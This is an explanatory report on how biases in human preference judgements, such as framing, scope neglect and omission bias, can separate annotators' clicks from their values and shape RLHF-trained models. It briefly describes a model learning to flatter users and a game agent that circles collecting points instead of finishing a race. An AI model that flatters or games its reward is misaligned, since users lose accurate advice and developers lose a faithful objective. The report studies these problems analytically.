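# How Biases in Human Preference Judgements Separate Particular Choices from Abstract Values

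## Learning values from particular choices

People's choices between particular options do not always follow their general standards. The wording of a question, the order of the options or one vivid detail can change a choice. When a feature that should make no difference consistently moves choices in one direction, psychologists call the effect a cognitive bias, though what "should" means here is disputed. For decades, mainly psychologists and economists studied these biases. They now also concern people who build AI systems, because a common way to teach a system what people want is to show people pairs of outputs, record which one they pick, and train the system on those picks.

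### Judgements, values and their neighbours

A specific preference judgement is a person's verdict on particular options in a particular situation, such as "this reply is better than that one". An abstract value is a general standard a person holds across situations, such as honesty, fairness or thrift. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026), a study of software agents that operate websites, makes a similar distinction. A preference for vegan food directly indicates what to click, while a value such as frugality permits several courses of action, and someone has to work out what it means in each case.

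A desire differs from both. It is a pull towards something that people can feel without endorsing, as when someone who is giving up smoking wants a cigarette. A goal is an outcome that someone pursues in a given setting, like finishing a novel by spring. Moral principles are supposed to bind people whether or not they care about them. An abstract value belongs to the person who holds it and, like thrift, need not be moral.

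Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human intentions or values, use the words "values" and "preferences" loosely. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers and found researchers using "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably. They suggest that values are the most general, that goals form when values are applied in a context, and that preferences rank the options in light of both. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, annotated 94 papers and report that most never define values and let preferences stand in for them. They built their sample starting from four highly cited papers, most of them about training on human preferences, so it probably over-represents work that focuses on preferences. The word "value" can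 also mislead because, as Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, in reinforcement learning it means a numerical estimate of future reward and has nothing to do with ethics.

Suppose an annotator whose job is to compare a chatbot's outputs values candour. She tells people so, is grateful to blunt friends, and would be annoyed to learn that a colleague had been softening his comments on her work. She is shown two replies to a user who has pasted in a short story and asked whether it is ready to submit. In reply A, the chatbot says frankly that the first two pages drag and that most readers will guess the ending. In reply B, it flatters the user by calling the story gripping and recommending that they send it off today. The criticisms in A are accurate, but after reading both replies she picks B.

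Her pick is a specific preference judgement that conflicts with an abstract value she sincerely holds. In this report, such a conflict within one person is called a mismatch, a term that leaves open which side is wrong. Her click would look the same whether the pleasant tone swayed her or she noticed that the user sounded fragile and acted on kindness, which may matter to her as well as candour.

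### From choices to a trained model

Value learning means inferring what people value from their choices, ratings or statements, so that an AI system can act on it. Shah's *What is ambitious value learning?* describes the most far-reaching version, in which the learner derives an explicit utility function from human behaviour and the system then maximises it. A utility function is a rule that gives every outcome a score. The aim is for the system to do better than people by their own standards, which it could not do by merely imitating them, since a system that imitated an annotator would flatter whenever she did.

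The best-known practical method is more modest. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model to produce outputs that a second model, fitted to human judgements, scores highly. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, did not invent the idea, but they scaled it up to deep neural networks, using Atari games and simulated robots. Their procedure ran as a loop:

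1. The agent acts, and software selects pairs of short clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long.
2. A person watches a pair and marks one clip as better, both as equally good, or the two as impossible to compare. Pairs with the last mark drop out of the data.
3. A neural network, the reward model, learns to give each clip a score such that the scores predict the person's choices.
4. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, adjusts the agent so that its behaviour earns higher scores.

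Contractors took three to five seconds on average to compare each pair, and about an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, and called the result InstructGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote examples of good answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on these. The contractors then ranked four to nine outputs for the same prompt. A ranking of K outputs contains K(K−1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36. The team fitted a reward model to these comparisons and trained the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the version fine-tuned on the written examples.

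The method worked very well by its own measure. Contractors preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, and contractors who had supplied no training data had much the same preferences. But the main measure was also a pairwise human judgement, so a bias that affected the training comparisons could affect the evaluation too. The contractors who supplied the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. This figure measures how much individuals differ, so it cannot reveal a bias they all share, which would if anything raise agreement.

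If the annotator had worked on such a project, the data would have recorded her click as "B over A" but not her belief in candour. The fitting would have raised the scores of replies resembling B and lowered those of replies resembling A, and the later training would have made replies like B more frequent.

Newer methods change parts of this chain. Direct preference optimisation skips the separate reward model but, as Smart and colleagues note, still learns from a dataset of preferences. To save money, many developers now have another AI model make the comparisons, a practice that *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes as widespread in recent work. Human judgement still has an indirect influence, because language models pick up human biases from their training text and feedback.

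### The choice model

To fit scores to choices, a developer needs a rule that connects the two. The standard one is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r_A − r_B)))

P(A over B) is the probability that the person picks A when B is the alternative. The rewards r_A and r_B measure how good each option is for the person choosing. exp is the exponential function, and β (beta) is the rationality parameter, which sets how reliably choices follow differences in reward.

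Statisticians call this rule the Bradley–Terry model. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) presents it as a special case of a more general rule, in which the probability of choosing any option from a set is proportional to exp(β × its reward). With two options, the probability of choosing A is exp(βr_A) / (exp(βr_A) + exp(βr_B)), and dividing top and bottom by exp(βr_A) gives the formula above. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding ten to both doesn't change it. Christiano and colleagues compare the model to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings gives the probability that one player beats the other.

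If β = 1 and the frank reply is better by 0.4 by the annotator's own values, she picks it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.4)), or about 0.60. She picks the flattering reply about four times in ten, so one flattering pick is unsurprising under the model. With β = 5 and the same difference, she picks the frank reply with a probability of about 0.88. With β = 0, she picks each reply with a probability of 0.5. In the limit as β grows, she always picks the better option, and each choice becomes a hard constraint on the rewards.

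A learner applies the rule in reverse, treating each choice as evidence about rewards it does not know. Suppose it starts with equal confidence in two hypotheses, that frank replies are better by 0.4 and that flattering replies are better by 0.4. One flattering pick raises the probability of the second hypothesis to 0.60, and ten flattering picks on similar pairs raise it to about 0.98. Training for large reward models usually adjusts the scores to reduce a penalty instead of tracking hypotheses. The penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the scores gave to the person's actual choice. It is 0.91 for a pick with probability 0.40 and 0.51 for a pick with probability 0.60, so reducing it moves the scores towards whatever people picked.

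Doubling β while halving every reward leaves the predictions unchanged, so a developer can set β to 1 without loss, provided that one value fits every person and every comparison. (The β in Ouyang and colleagues' training objective is a different quantity, the weight of the penalty for drifting.) Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, since people sometimes slip even when one option is far better. This lowers the 0.60 above to 0.59 and caps the probability at 0.95, however large the difference in reward. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) finds that setting β too high is particularly harmful, because the learner then reads too much into slips.

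### Why developers ask for particular judgements

Developers can't easily avoid the risk of mismatch by asking people for their values outright, because people are bad at stating them. McKinlay and colleagues found repeated reports in the literature that people struggle to express values without concrete examples and cannot compare enough scenarios in their heads to cover every eventuality. The annotator can judge a pair of replies in a minute, but if a developer asked her to write down exactly when kindness should take priority over candour, she would need pages of exceptions and would still leave some out.

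Comparisons are also easier to give than other kinds of feedback. Christiano and colleagues found that in some domains people could compare two clips more easily than they could give each a numerical score, and that the comparisons were just as useful for learning. People can also often recognise good behaviour that they could not demonstrate, such as the movements of a robot with many joints. And for some tasks, people can say which response they prefer even though there is no correct answer to check against. Lambert gives the example of two chatbots' poems about an optimistic goldfish.

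Particular judgements also cover cases that no principle anticipated, which is where written objectives tend to fail. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, describes an agent trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game. The agent went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. "Be honest" is a better objective than a game score, but it does not settle whether to offer criticism that a user has not asked for. In a set of thousands of verdicts on real conversations, some will bear on that question.

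A reader objected to this reasoning in the discussion under Shah's essay, arguing that pointing a learner at human behaviour only looks simpler than writing the values down. Many aims fit the same behaviour, so someone still has to specify how the learner should interpret it, and can get that specification wrong. Shah agreed and said that the essays to follow would make much the same points.

### What the choices are supposed to reveal

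Whether a flattering pick is a problem depends on what developers want the system to follow. Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, distinguishes six things it could follow. Suppose the annotator later asks the trained system whether a story she wrote is ready to submit.

| Target | What the system does | In the annotator's case |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What she tells it to do | Answers the literal question, yes or no |
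| Expressed intentions | What she means by the request | Gives an assessment that helps her decide |
| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour shows she prefers | Praises the story, as her picks suggest |
| Informed (or ideal) preferences | What she would want if she were rational and informed | Probably names the flaws |
| Interests | What is best for her, objectively | Names the flaws, perhaps at a better moment |
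| Values | What it morally ought to do, as she or her society defines it | Is candid, if candour is the standard that governs |

Gabriel finds difficulties with all six targets. A system that takes instructions literally can give people what they asked for but did not want, as in the story of King Midas. Intentions can be misinformed or harmful. Revealed preferences include choices that hurt the chooser and wishes about how other people should live, and people who have had little learn to want less. To use informed preferences, a developer must correct the choices people actually make, and even fully informed people can have cruel aims. An action can be in a person's interest even if she has no right to do it, as with theft. To use values as the target, someone must decide which values count and whose. Gabriel still favours an approach based on principles, which can combine the other targets.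 He argues that learning from people's existing choices cannot by itself make AI ethical, because people can be mistaken.

RLHF is closest to revealed preferences, but the match is loose because annotators state their preferences in an artificial task, usually about a request that somebody else wrote. Ouyang and colleagues describe InstructGPT as aligned to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not to any broader notion of "human values". They told contractors to put helpfulness to the user first during training, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so the training judgements were based on somewhat different priorities from the ones the team cared about most.

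Many researchers nonetheless treat preferences as an adequate representation of values. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call this view "preferentist" and reject it. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, so a record of preferences leaves out those reasons and values. According to *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), RLHF also rests on the assumption that people give their preferences rationally and in line with their long-term objectives. Annotators' choices may violate this assumption.

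### The argument from biased judgements to misaligned systems

The concern about such clicks comes down to an argument with four premises:

1. Value learning takes particular judgements as its evidence.
2. Features that the judge would not endorse shift some of these judgements systematically.
3. A learner cannot separate the shift from the value without further assumptions.
4. Optimising what the learner has inferred can enlarge the error.

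If all four hold, a system could act against values that most of its annotators sincerely share, even though the training worked as its designers intended.

A pleasant tone tips the annotator towards reply B, though she would not defend it as a reason, and it tips many of her colleagues the same way. The learner has only their clicks as evidence, so it cannot distinguish someone who thinks flattery is good for users from someone who is swayed by it but wouldn't endorse it. Purely random errors would average out over many comparisons, but a shared bias would not. Yet the usual model, with its fixed β, treats every departure from reward as uniform noise, as Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) observe in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*. Training then searches for the highest-scoring reply, which may be far more flattering than either of the two the annotator saw.

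## When a judgement counts as biased

Whether the annotator's choice of the flattering response was biased depends on the standard used to judge it. Researchers mostly use one of three standards: equivalent descriptions should get the same answer, judgements should be accurate, or people should choose as they would under better conditions, such as with fuller information. The same choice can meet one standard and fail another.

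### Consistency across descriptions

Invariance requires a person to give the same answer whenever two descriptions present the same choice. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, describe a choice between a treatment with a 10% mortality rate and one with a 90% survival rate. Most people lean towards the second, although the two rates are equivalent. An observer can detect this inconsistency without knowing anything about the person's values, so invariance is the easiest of the standards to test.

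A failed test does not show which answer to keep. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses an experiment in which Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler had students value a coffee mug. Some students chose between a mug and various sums of money. Others were given the mug and then chose whether to sell it back at each of the same prices. Both groups could leave with either the mug or the money, but the median valuation was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers. Hardly anyone would say that being given the mug is a good reason to more than double its value, but the data don't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

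A consistency check also can't detect a mistake that an annotator always makes, such as picking the flattering reply regardless of the order of the replies or the wording of the instructions.

People can also disagree about which choices are equivalent. Infante and colleagues take up a puzzle from the economist Maurice Allais, which the statistician Leonard Savage discussed in 1954. A person chooses between Gambles 1 and 2 and then, separately, between Gambles 3 and 4. Each gamble pays according to which of 100 lottery tickets comes up:

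| Ticket | Gamble 1 | Gamble 2 | Gamble 3 | Gamble 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $0 | $500,000 | $0 |
| 2–11 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 |
| 12–100 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 | $0 |

Many people, including Savage at first, prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 but Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. Within each pair, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble is chosen, so Savage thought they should not affect the choice. On the other eleven tickets, Gamble 1 is identical to Gamble 3 and Gamble 2 to Gamble 4, so anyone who prefers 1 to 2 should prefer 3 to 4. Savage kept his theory and treated his first reaction as an error. But someone who values certainty could reply that the two choices were never equivalent, because only Gamble 1 guarantees a prize. The decision theorist Michael Bacharach argued more generally that whether a choice counts as inconsistent depends on which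 options the theorist classifies as the same.

### Accuracy

When a judgement concerns fact or logic, we can check which answer is wrong. Infante and colleagues mention energy suppliers that sell exactly the same product under different tariffs. Consumers presumably want to pay less for a given quantity, so those who misread a complicated tariff and choose a more expensive supplier have made a mistake that anyone can confirm by calculating the cost. The economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin extend the idea to beliefs about probability. They infer what a person believes from the bets he accepts, assuming that he prefers more money to less and better odds of the outcomes he likes. If those beliefs differ from the actual frequencies, they count the difference as a mistake and work out what he would have chosen without it.

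An accuracy test can catch a mistake that someone makes every time, which an invariance test cannot, but it needs a fact to check against. Infante and colleagues describe a field experiment in which workers chose a snack for delivery a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, were more likely to pick something unhealthy. The time of day when they chose seems a poor reason to eat something different a week later, but there is no objective ranking of apples and Mars bars to show which choice was the mistake. In the annotator's case, there is a fact about whether most readers will guess the story's ending, but there may not be one about how much a kind tone should count.

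### The person's own better judgement

Many philosophers answer such questions by appealing to the person's idealised preference, which is what she would prefer under improved conditions, such as full information and careful reflection. By this standard, the annotator's choice of the flattering reply was biased if she would have chosen the frank one had she understood how each would serve the user and noticed how the tone was affecting her.

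This test can identify a bias that a person shows every time, even when no outside fact shows which judgement is correct. But nobody can observe an idealised preference, so anyone using the test has to estimate it, and people who disagree about what the improved conditions are will estimate it differently.

### Other explanations for the same pick

A bias is only one of several things that could have produced the annotator's click:

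| Explanation | What happened | What would suggest it |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive bias | The pleasant tone swayed her, though she would reject it as a reason | Her picks lean towards pleasant replies across many different users |
| Random error | Her attention lapsed | Her picks scatter around a usual choice when the pair comes back |
| Non-attitude | She has no view on how frank a chatbot should be and clicked something | Her answers to related questions do not fit together |
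| False belief | She thought the criticisms in reply A were wrong | Her pick changes when she learns that they are accurate |
| Weakness of will | She judged A better but picked B because it was nicer to read | She says so, perhaps with regret |
| Sensitivity to context | The user sounded fragile, and she thinks that a good reason to be gentle | She defends the pick, and picks A when the user sounds robust |

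The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that many survey respondents hold no real opinion on the policies that pollsters ask about. These people may follow whatever the wording or order suggests rather than answer at random. Their answers would then shift systematically without reflecting any value they hold.

Weakness of will also pushes choices in one direction, but the person knows at the time that she is acting against her judgement, whereas a biased person usually does not. Economists often group the two together, as does the philosopher Daniel Hausman, who lists weakness of will, inattention and a preference for the status quo among the flaws that distort preferences. The grouping is often harmless, but the remedies differ. Information can correct a false belief, but someone with a weak will may already have all the information she needs.

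### Full information and its critics

Richard Brandt, Peter Railton and Michael Smith developed influential versions of the idealised standard. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives two examples in which a person's actual desires seem an unreliable guide to what is good for her. A woman may long to marry her high school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. Someone who would love pineapple but has never tasted it may not want any. On a full-information account, what is good for a person depends on what she would want if she knew what her options were like.

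Brandt's version appeals to the desires of the fully informed self. Railton asks what that self would want the actual person to want, which can differ from what it wants for itself. A fully informed version of the annotator would have no use for feedback on her own short story, but would probably want her actual self to get some. Smith applies a similar test to reasons for action and asks what a fully rational version of the annotator would want her to do.

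Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable. His main objection concerns comparing whole lives. Knowing what a life is like seems to require living it, so the idealised person would have to sample many lives. If she lives them in sequence and remembers each one, her memories change how she experiences the later ones. Nobody who remembers a modern city, for example, can experience a sheltered village as its inhabitants do. If she forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end, she has many conflicting standpoints and no obvious way to combine them. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's remark that the limitations the account removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". Rosati (1995) raises a related doubt about whether anyone can evaluate options except from within the lives those options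 lead to.

Defenders have several replies, some of them in Gwern's forum summary, *Against utilitarianism*, and the discussion below it. Gwern thinks the argument requires a judge who never errs, a standard no moral theory could meet. One commenter suggests that if some well-informed versions of a person recommend one life and others recommend another, the two lives may be incomparable. Murphy allows that an account that requires less information might escape the criticisms.

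It seems enough for an annotator comparing two chatbot replies to know whether the criticisms are accurate, how writers tend to take them, and that a pleasant tone affects her. She does not have to live the user's life. Sobel's objection is stronger for broader questions, such as whether people should grow up with assistants that always reassure them, because a judge's answer may depend on whether she grew up with one herself.

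Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, asks why anyone who thinks that preferences determine what is good should idealise them. He compares idealising preferences to checking a watch. Charging the battery makes sense because the time does not depend on what the watch reads. If it did, any reading would be correct and the battery would not matter. Similarly, improving the conditions for forming preferences makes sense if preferences are evidence of an independent fact about what is good, but then that fact is the standard. If preferences make things good, Enoch sees no reason to prefer the improved ones. He makes one partial exception for philosophers who openly set out to revise the ordinary idea of value.

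Sobel answered in 2009 that information lets a person's preference respond to the option as it really is. Someone who wanted to find out which ice cream a person likes best would have her clean her palate between flavours and would vary the order. The tester can take both precautions without assuming that a particular flavour ought to win. Enoch was not persuaded and pressed the challenge again in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

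Sobel's answer works well for some corrections and poorly for others. Showing the annotator the two replies in both orders favours neither reply, much like cleaning the palate between tastings. But rewriting reply B in a flat tone before she compares them removes a bias only if warmth is no part of what makes a reply good, so whoever rewrites it has already taken a view on whether warmth matters. Enoch's challenge applies to this second kind of correction.

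### Is there a rational agent underneath?

Economists met the same problem when they tried to measure people's welfare from choices that depended on irrelevant details. Infante and colleagues describe a proposal by Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, which works as follows:

1. Describe each choice as a set of objects together with "ancillary conditions", features of the setting that may affect the choice but that the analyst treats as irrelevant to welfare.
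2. Rank one object above another only if the person's choices favour it whatever the ancillary conditions.
3. Leave the remaining pairs unranked.
4. To rank more pairs, discard choices made under conditions that impaired the person's ability to pay attention, process information or carry out her intentions, and compare again.

Suppose the annotator picks the frank reply in the morning and the flattering one at the end of a long shift. Steps 1 to 3 then produce no ranking. If the analyst decides that tiredness impaired the later pick and discards it, the frank reply ranks higher. The procedure helps less with the pleasant tone, because someone has to decide whether tone belongs to the object or to the ancillary conditions, and this cannot be determined from the choices.

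Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker propose a mathematical correction. They imagine a physician who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and has only the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. She fits a psychological model to those answers, with terms for known distortions such as the extra weight people give to losses. She then replaces the estimated distortions with the values that expected utility theory implies, and uses the corrected model to choose the treatment.

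Infante and colleagues object that such methods treat a person as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that nobody has shown that this agent exists. In their example, Joe goes to a cafeteria and takes either cream cake or fruit, whichever is more prominent on the counter. They imagine a "SuperReasoner" who has Joe's feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, all available information, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, and ask whether the cake's position would still matter to him. He knows exactly how much the fruit would help his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but there is no known rule of reasoning for weighing one against the other. If reasoning can't settle the question, he breaks no principle by following his inclination towards the more prominent item. He could invent a fixed preference for the sake of consistency, but we would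 learn very little from it about what Joe wants.

Hausman partly defends correcting preferences. He defines a preference as a ranking that accounts for everything the person considers relevant, so a preference that changed with the cake's position would be incoherent. Infante and colleagues accept this for the sake of argument, but point out that Hausman does not claim that sound reasoning can rank every pair of options. They later acknowledged in *'On the Econ within'* (2016), a reply to Hausman, that he does not fully endorse the approach they criticise. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends the approach by treating rationality as coherence among a person's attitudes. On this account, purified preferences do not require a hidden reasoner to produce them.

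The objection doesn't change the status of clear mistakes, such as choosing a more expensive tariff for the same electricity. It matters for cases like the mug, where removing the influence of the setting may leave no ranking to recover. The standard choice model of value learning assumes that each reply has a definite reward for the annotator, which her clicks reveal imperfectly. If she has never decided how to weigh candour against kindness, some of those rewards may not exist until somebody asks her.

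### Harm by omission

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal or greater harm that results from doing nothing. Dentella and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is heading for three pedestrians and could turn left and hit one instead. A car with the bias would stay on course. Calling this an error assumes that the car should minimise the number of victims. Many people, including many moral philosophers, think that doing harm is worse than allowing it, and may conclude that the car should not turn.

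Accuracy can't settle the disagreement because neither side has miscounted, and invariance can't because the two sides disagree about whether killing one person and letting three die are morally different kinds of act. But an experimenter could use invariance for a narrower test, by describing the same medical decision as "switching off the ventilator" to some people and "not continuing ventilation" to others. Even someone who believes that doing harm is worse than allowing it has no reason to answer differently because of the label.

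The idealised standard can give different results for different people. Suppose a disease would kill 10 in 100,000 children, a vaccine would prevent it but kill 5 in 100,000, and two parents refuse the vaccine. After reflection, one says that only his child's chances of survival mattered and that he had been afraid of causing a death himself. His refusal was biased according to his own standard. The other parent stands by her refusal because she believes that a parent must not take an action that could kill her child, even to reduce the overall risk. A critic could object that a common defence of the distinction between doing and allowing is that it protects one person from being sacrificed for others, while here the same child bears both risks. The critic could also ask whether she would refuse a risky operation that improved the child's chances. Her replies would be better evidence of whether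 she holds the principle than her refusal is. Automatically correcting both refusals would remove the first parent's bias but also overrule the second parent's values.

### Judgements that change over weeks

A person may also answer the same question differently a few days later. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain and, in the larger of the two studies, how long they had waited. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the order of the patients and features varied. The team analysed only the 19 people in Study One and 52 in Study Two who had answered at least half the questions.

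Instability was measured as the proportion of answers that differed from the participant's own more frequent choice for that pair. In Study Two it was 1% or less for three pairs on which almost everyone agreed, and 12–14% for three controversial pairs. The paper's abstract gives about 10–18% for controversial pairs across both studies. Two answers from the same person would conflict more often than these percentages suggest. If someone departs from their usual choice 14% of the time, independently each time, any two of their answers will differ with probability 2 × 0.86 × 0.14, or about 24%.

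Close calls seem to explain the changes better than haste does. Participants took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice. On one controversial pair, they averaged 13.7 seconds for those answers and 9.1 for their usual ones. They could also correct a choice before confirming it, but did so in less than 2% of trials. To examine close calls, the team estimated how much weight each participant gave to each feature and used the weights to score the patients. On controversial pairs, people whose scores for the two patients were close tended to be less stable, as expected under the Bradley–Terry rule, which makes a choice between nearly equal options close to a coin toss. Boerstler and colleagues note that someone who is indifferent between two patients could follow a stable policy and still give different answers.

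The team also fitted a separate model to each session. In Study Two, models of the same person from different sessions agreed in about 80% of their predictions, while models of different people agreed in 73%. Some of the apparent inconsistency within a person comes from the modelling, because when the team ran the same analysis on artificial answers from a completely consistent rule, the models still agreed only 89% of the time.

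*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design with more people. The analysis covered the 404 participants, out of 1,410, who gave valid answers in at least three of the five planned sessions. On average, they changed their answer to a repeated pair 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair, and were most stable on the pairs with the fewest trade-offs. Some participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. Others kept using many features, and the least stable of these also changed the weight they gave to each.

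For the 153 participants in the least stable group, a model trained on one session made more errors the further ahead it had to predict. This trend was statistically clear for three of the four training sessions. Random variation around fixed preferences would cause errors, but they would not increase with time. The participants' priorities may have shifted, although increasingly careless answers would have had the same effect.

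Keswani and colleagues want AI systems to follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from fatigue or lapses of attention. They conclude that choices alone are not enough to distinguish the two kinds of change. A participant who starts to ignore the patients' drinking history may have decided that counting it is unfair, or may just be tired. A simple test of invariance would flag her reversal either way. To apply the idealised standard, someone would have to ask for her reasons and find out whether she still accepts them when she is rested. Both studies put hypothetical cases to lay people over a period of days, so transplant doctors or patients might show more or less change.

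### Heuristics that work

Gerd Gigerenzer and other psychologists object to treating departures from logic as defects. Many biases come from heuristics, rules of thumb that save time and effort and often work well in the conditions where people use them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that many everyday decisions are too complex for anyone to make optimally, so a good heuristic may be the best method available.

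Dentella and colleagues build on Gigerenzer's work in a short commentary that reports no new experiment. They point out that a physician may describe a treatment in terms of survival because it compares well with the alternatives, so a patient who responds to that wording may be picking up a useful hint. They also argue that removing a bias from an AI system is never neutral, because someone has to choose what replaces it. The self-driving car must either turn or stay on course, and both options reflect a view about harm. They suggest that one alternative to removing every bias is to keep those that perform well in practice.

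They concede that performance varies with the context and that somebody has to decide what counts as performing well. This largely answers the objection. A heuristic performs well if it usually gives accurate answers or serves the person's aims, and we can use the same standard to identify where it fails. For example, a rule that is right nine times out of ten still gives a wrong answer in the remaining case, even though it may be well worth keeping.

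A heuristic can also fail when conditions change. Among friends, warmth is a reasonable sign of good advice, because warm people tend to care what happens to the person they are advising. It is a much poorer sign when people compare chatbot replies, since a language model can easily produce a warm tone whether the advice is good or bad.

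## How the description of the options shifts a judgement

The second premise of the argument is that features people would not endorse shift some of their judgements systematically. To test it, psychologists keep a choice the same, or nearly so, and change how they describe it. Four such effects often come up in discussions of human bias, and they involve the wording of outcomes, the size of a number, the presence of a named victim and distance in time. Later researchers have repeated the experiments on these effects, with very different results.

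### Lives saved and lives lost

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked people to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease that experts expected to kill 600 people. Each person chose between two programmes. One group read about lives saved and another read about lives lost:

| Wording | Sure option | Gamble | Share choosing the sure option |
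|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance that 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is | 72% |
| Lives lost | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that 600 die | 22% |

If 200 of the 600 survive, 400 die, so the two rows describe the same programmes. The abstract value here is that a life counts the same however it is described, and a person who holds it has no reason to answer the two versions differently. Assuming the two groups were alike, at least half of the people would take the sure option under the first wording and the gamble under the second, since 72 minus 22 is 50.

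The proposed explanation is that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, and the wording sets that point. "Saved" leads them to start from 600 deaths and count the lives gained, while "die" leads them to start from no deaths and count the lives lost. They also become less sensitive to changes further from the reference point, so the first hundred lives feel like more than the sixth hundred.

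A square root can approximate this declining sensitivity, though it probably exaggerates it. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth √200, or about 14.1, while a one-in-three chance of saving 600 is worth a third of √600, or about 8.2, so the sure option seems better. For losses, 400 certain deaths feel like −√400, or −20, while a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths feels like two thirds of −√600, or about −16.3, so the gamble seems less bad. The same curve makes people cautious about gains, as Tversky and Kahneman found in the first group, and willing to gamble to avoid losses.

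Tversky and Kahneman compare frames to viewpoints. A mountain can look taller than its neighbour from one side of a valley and shorter from the other. When people judge the same options differently under two descriptions, the inconsistency alone does not show which judgement is mistaken, as with the two prices for the coffee mug.

In *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), Richard Klein and colleagues gave the problem to 36 separate samples of participants. Preferences again moved in the predicted direction, although the effect was roughly half the original size.

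Researchers disagree more about whether the shift is an error. David Mandel argued in 2014 that many people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". On that reading, the sure option is better in the first version, so switching makes sense. The effect disappeared in his experiments when he wrote "exactly 200" and "exactly 400". However, Chick, Reyna and Corbin still found it after telling participants how to read the options (*Framing Effects Are Robust to Linguistic Disambiguation*, 2016). The "at least" reading may explain part of the shift, but it seems unlikely to explain all of it.

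Framing also affects judgements closer to ordinary life. McNeil et al. (1982) asked patients, physicians and graduate students to choose between surgery and radiation therapy for lung cancer. All three groups found surgery substantially more attractive when told the odds of living than when told the odds of dying. Surgery was also more attractive when the treatments were named than when they were unlabelled. The effect of naming need not be a bias, since people can infer things from a treatment's name that survival figures leave out, such as what the patient will go through. The effect of switching between odds of living and odds of dying can't be justified this way, because both carry the same information.

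### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

In the disease problem, people give different answers when the same facts are described differently. In scope neglect, they give nearly the same answer even when a quantity in the question changes by a large factor.

In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much their household would pay to cover oil-filled waste ponds in which migrating birds were drowning. One group read that the covers would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and another 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, which is about four cents per bird in the first group and less than a twentieth of a cent in the last. Most people who care about birds would agree that saving more of them is better, but the answers do not seem to reflect this value.

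Valuing the last 198,000 birds at $8 in total is odd, even for someone who doesn't value each bird equally. A family that would pay $80 for 2,000 birds may not have $8,000 for 200,000, and a person may reasonably care less about each additional bird once the population is safe, but neither makes so low a value likely.

Kahneman and others suggested that people picture a single exhausted bird, its feathers soaked in oil, and decide how much to pay based on how strongly they feel about it. The number of birds would then matter little because it does not change the image. Economists have also suggested that people are paying for the satisfaction of contributing to a good cause, and that they pay about the same for it whether the cause is large or small.

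The survey itself has serious critics. Desvousges and colleagues approached people in shopping malls, where a hurried shopper may just name a sum that sounds decent. The questionnaire also described the deaths as much less than 1%, less than 1%, or about 2% of the whole bird population, depending on the version. Someone who paid attention to these percentages could reasonably have concluded that the problem was minor in every version. Exxon, which funded the work, also had an interest in the result, because it faced claims for environmental damage after the Exxon Valdez oil spill and the government was considering such surveys as a way of setting damages.

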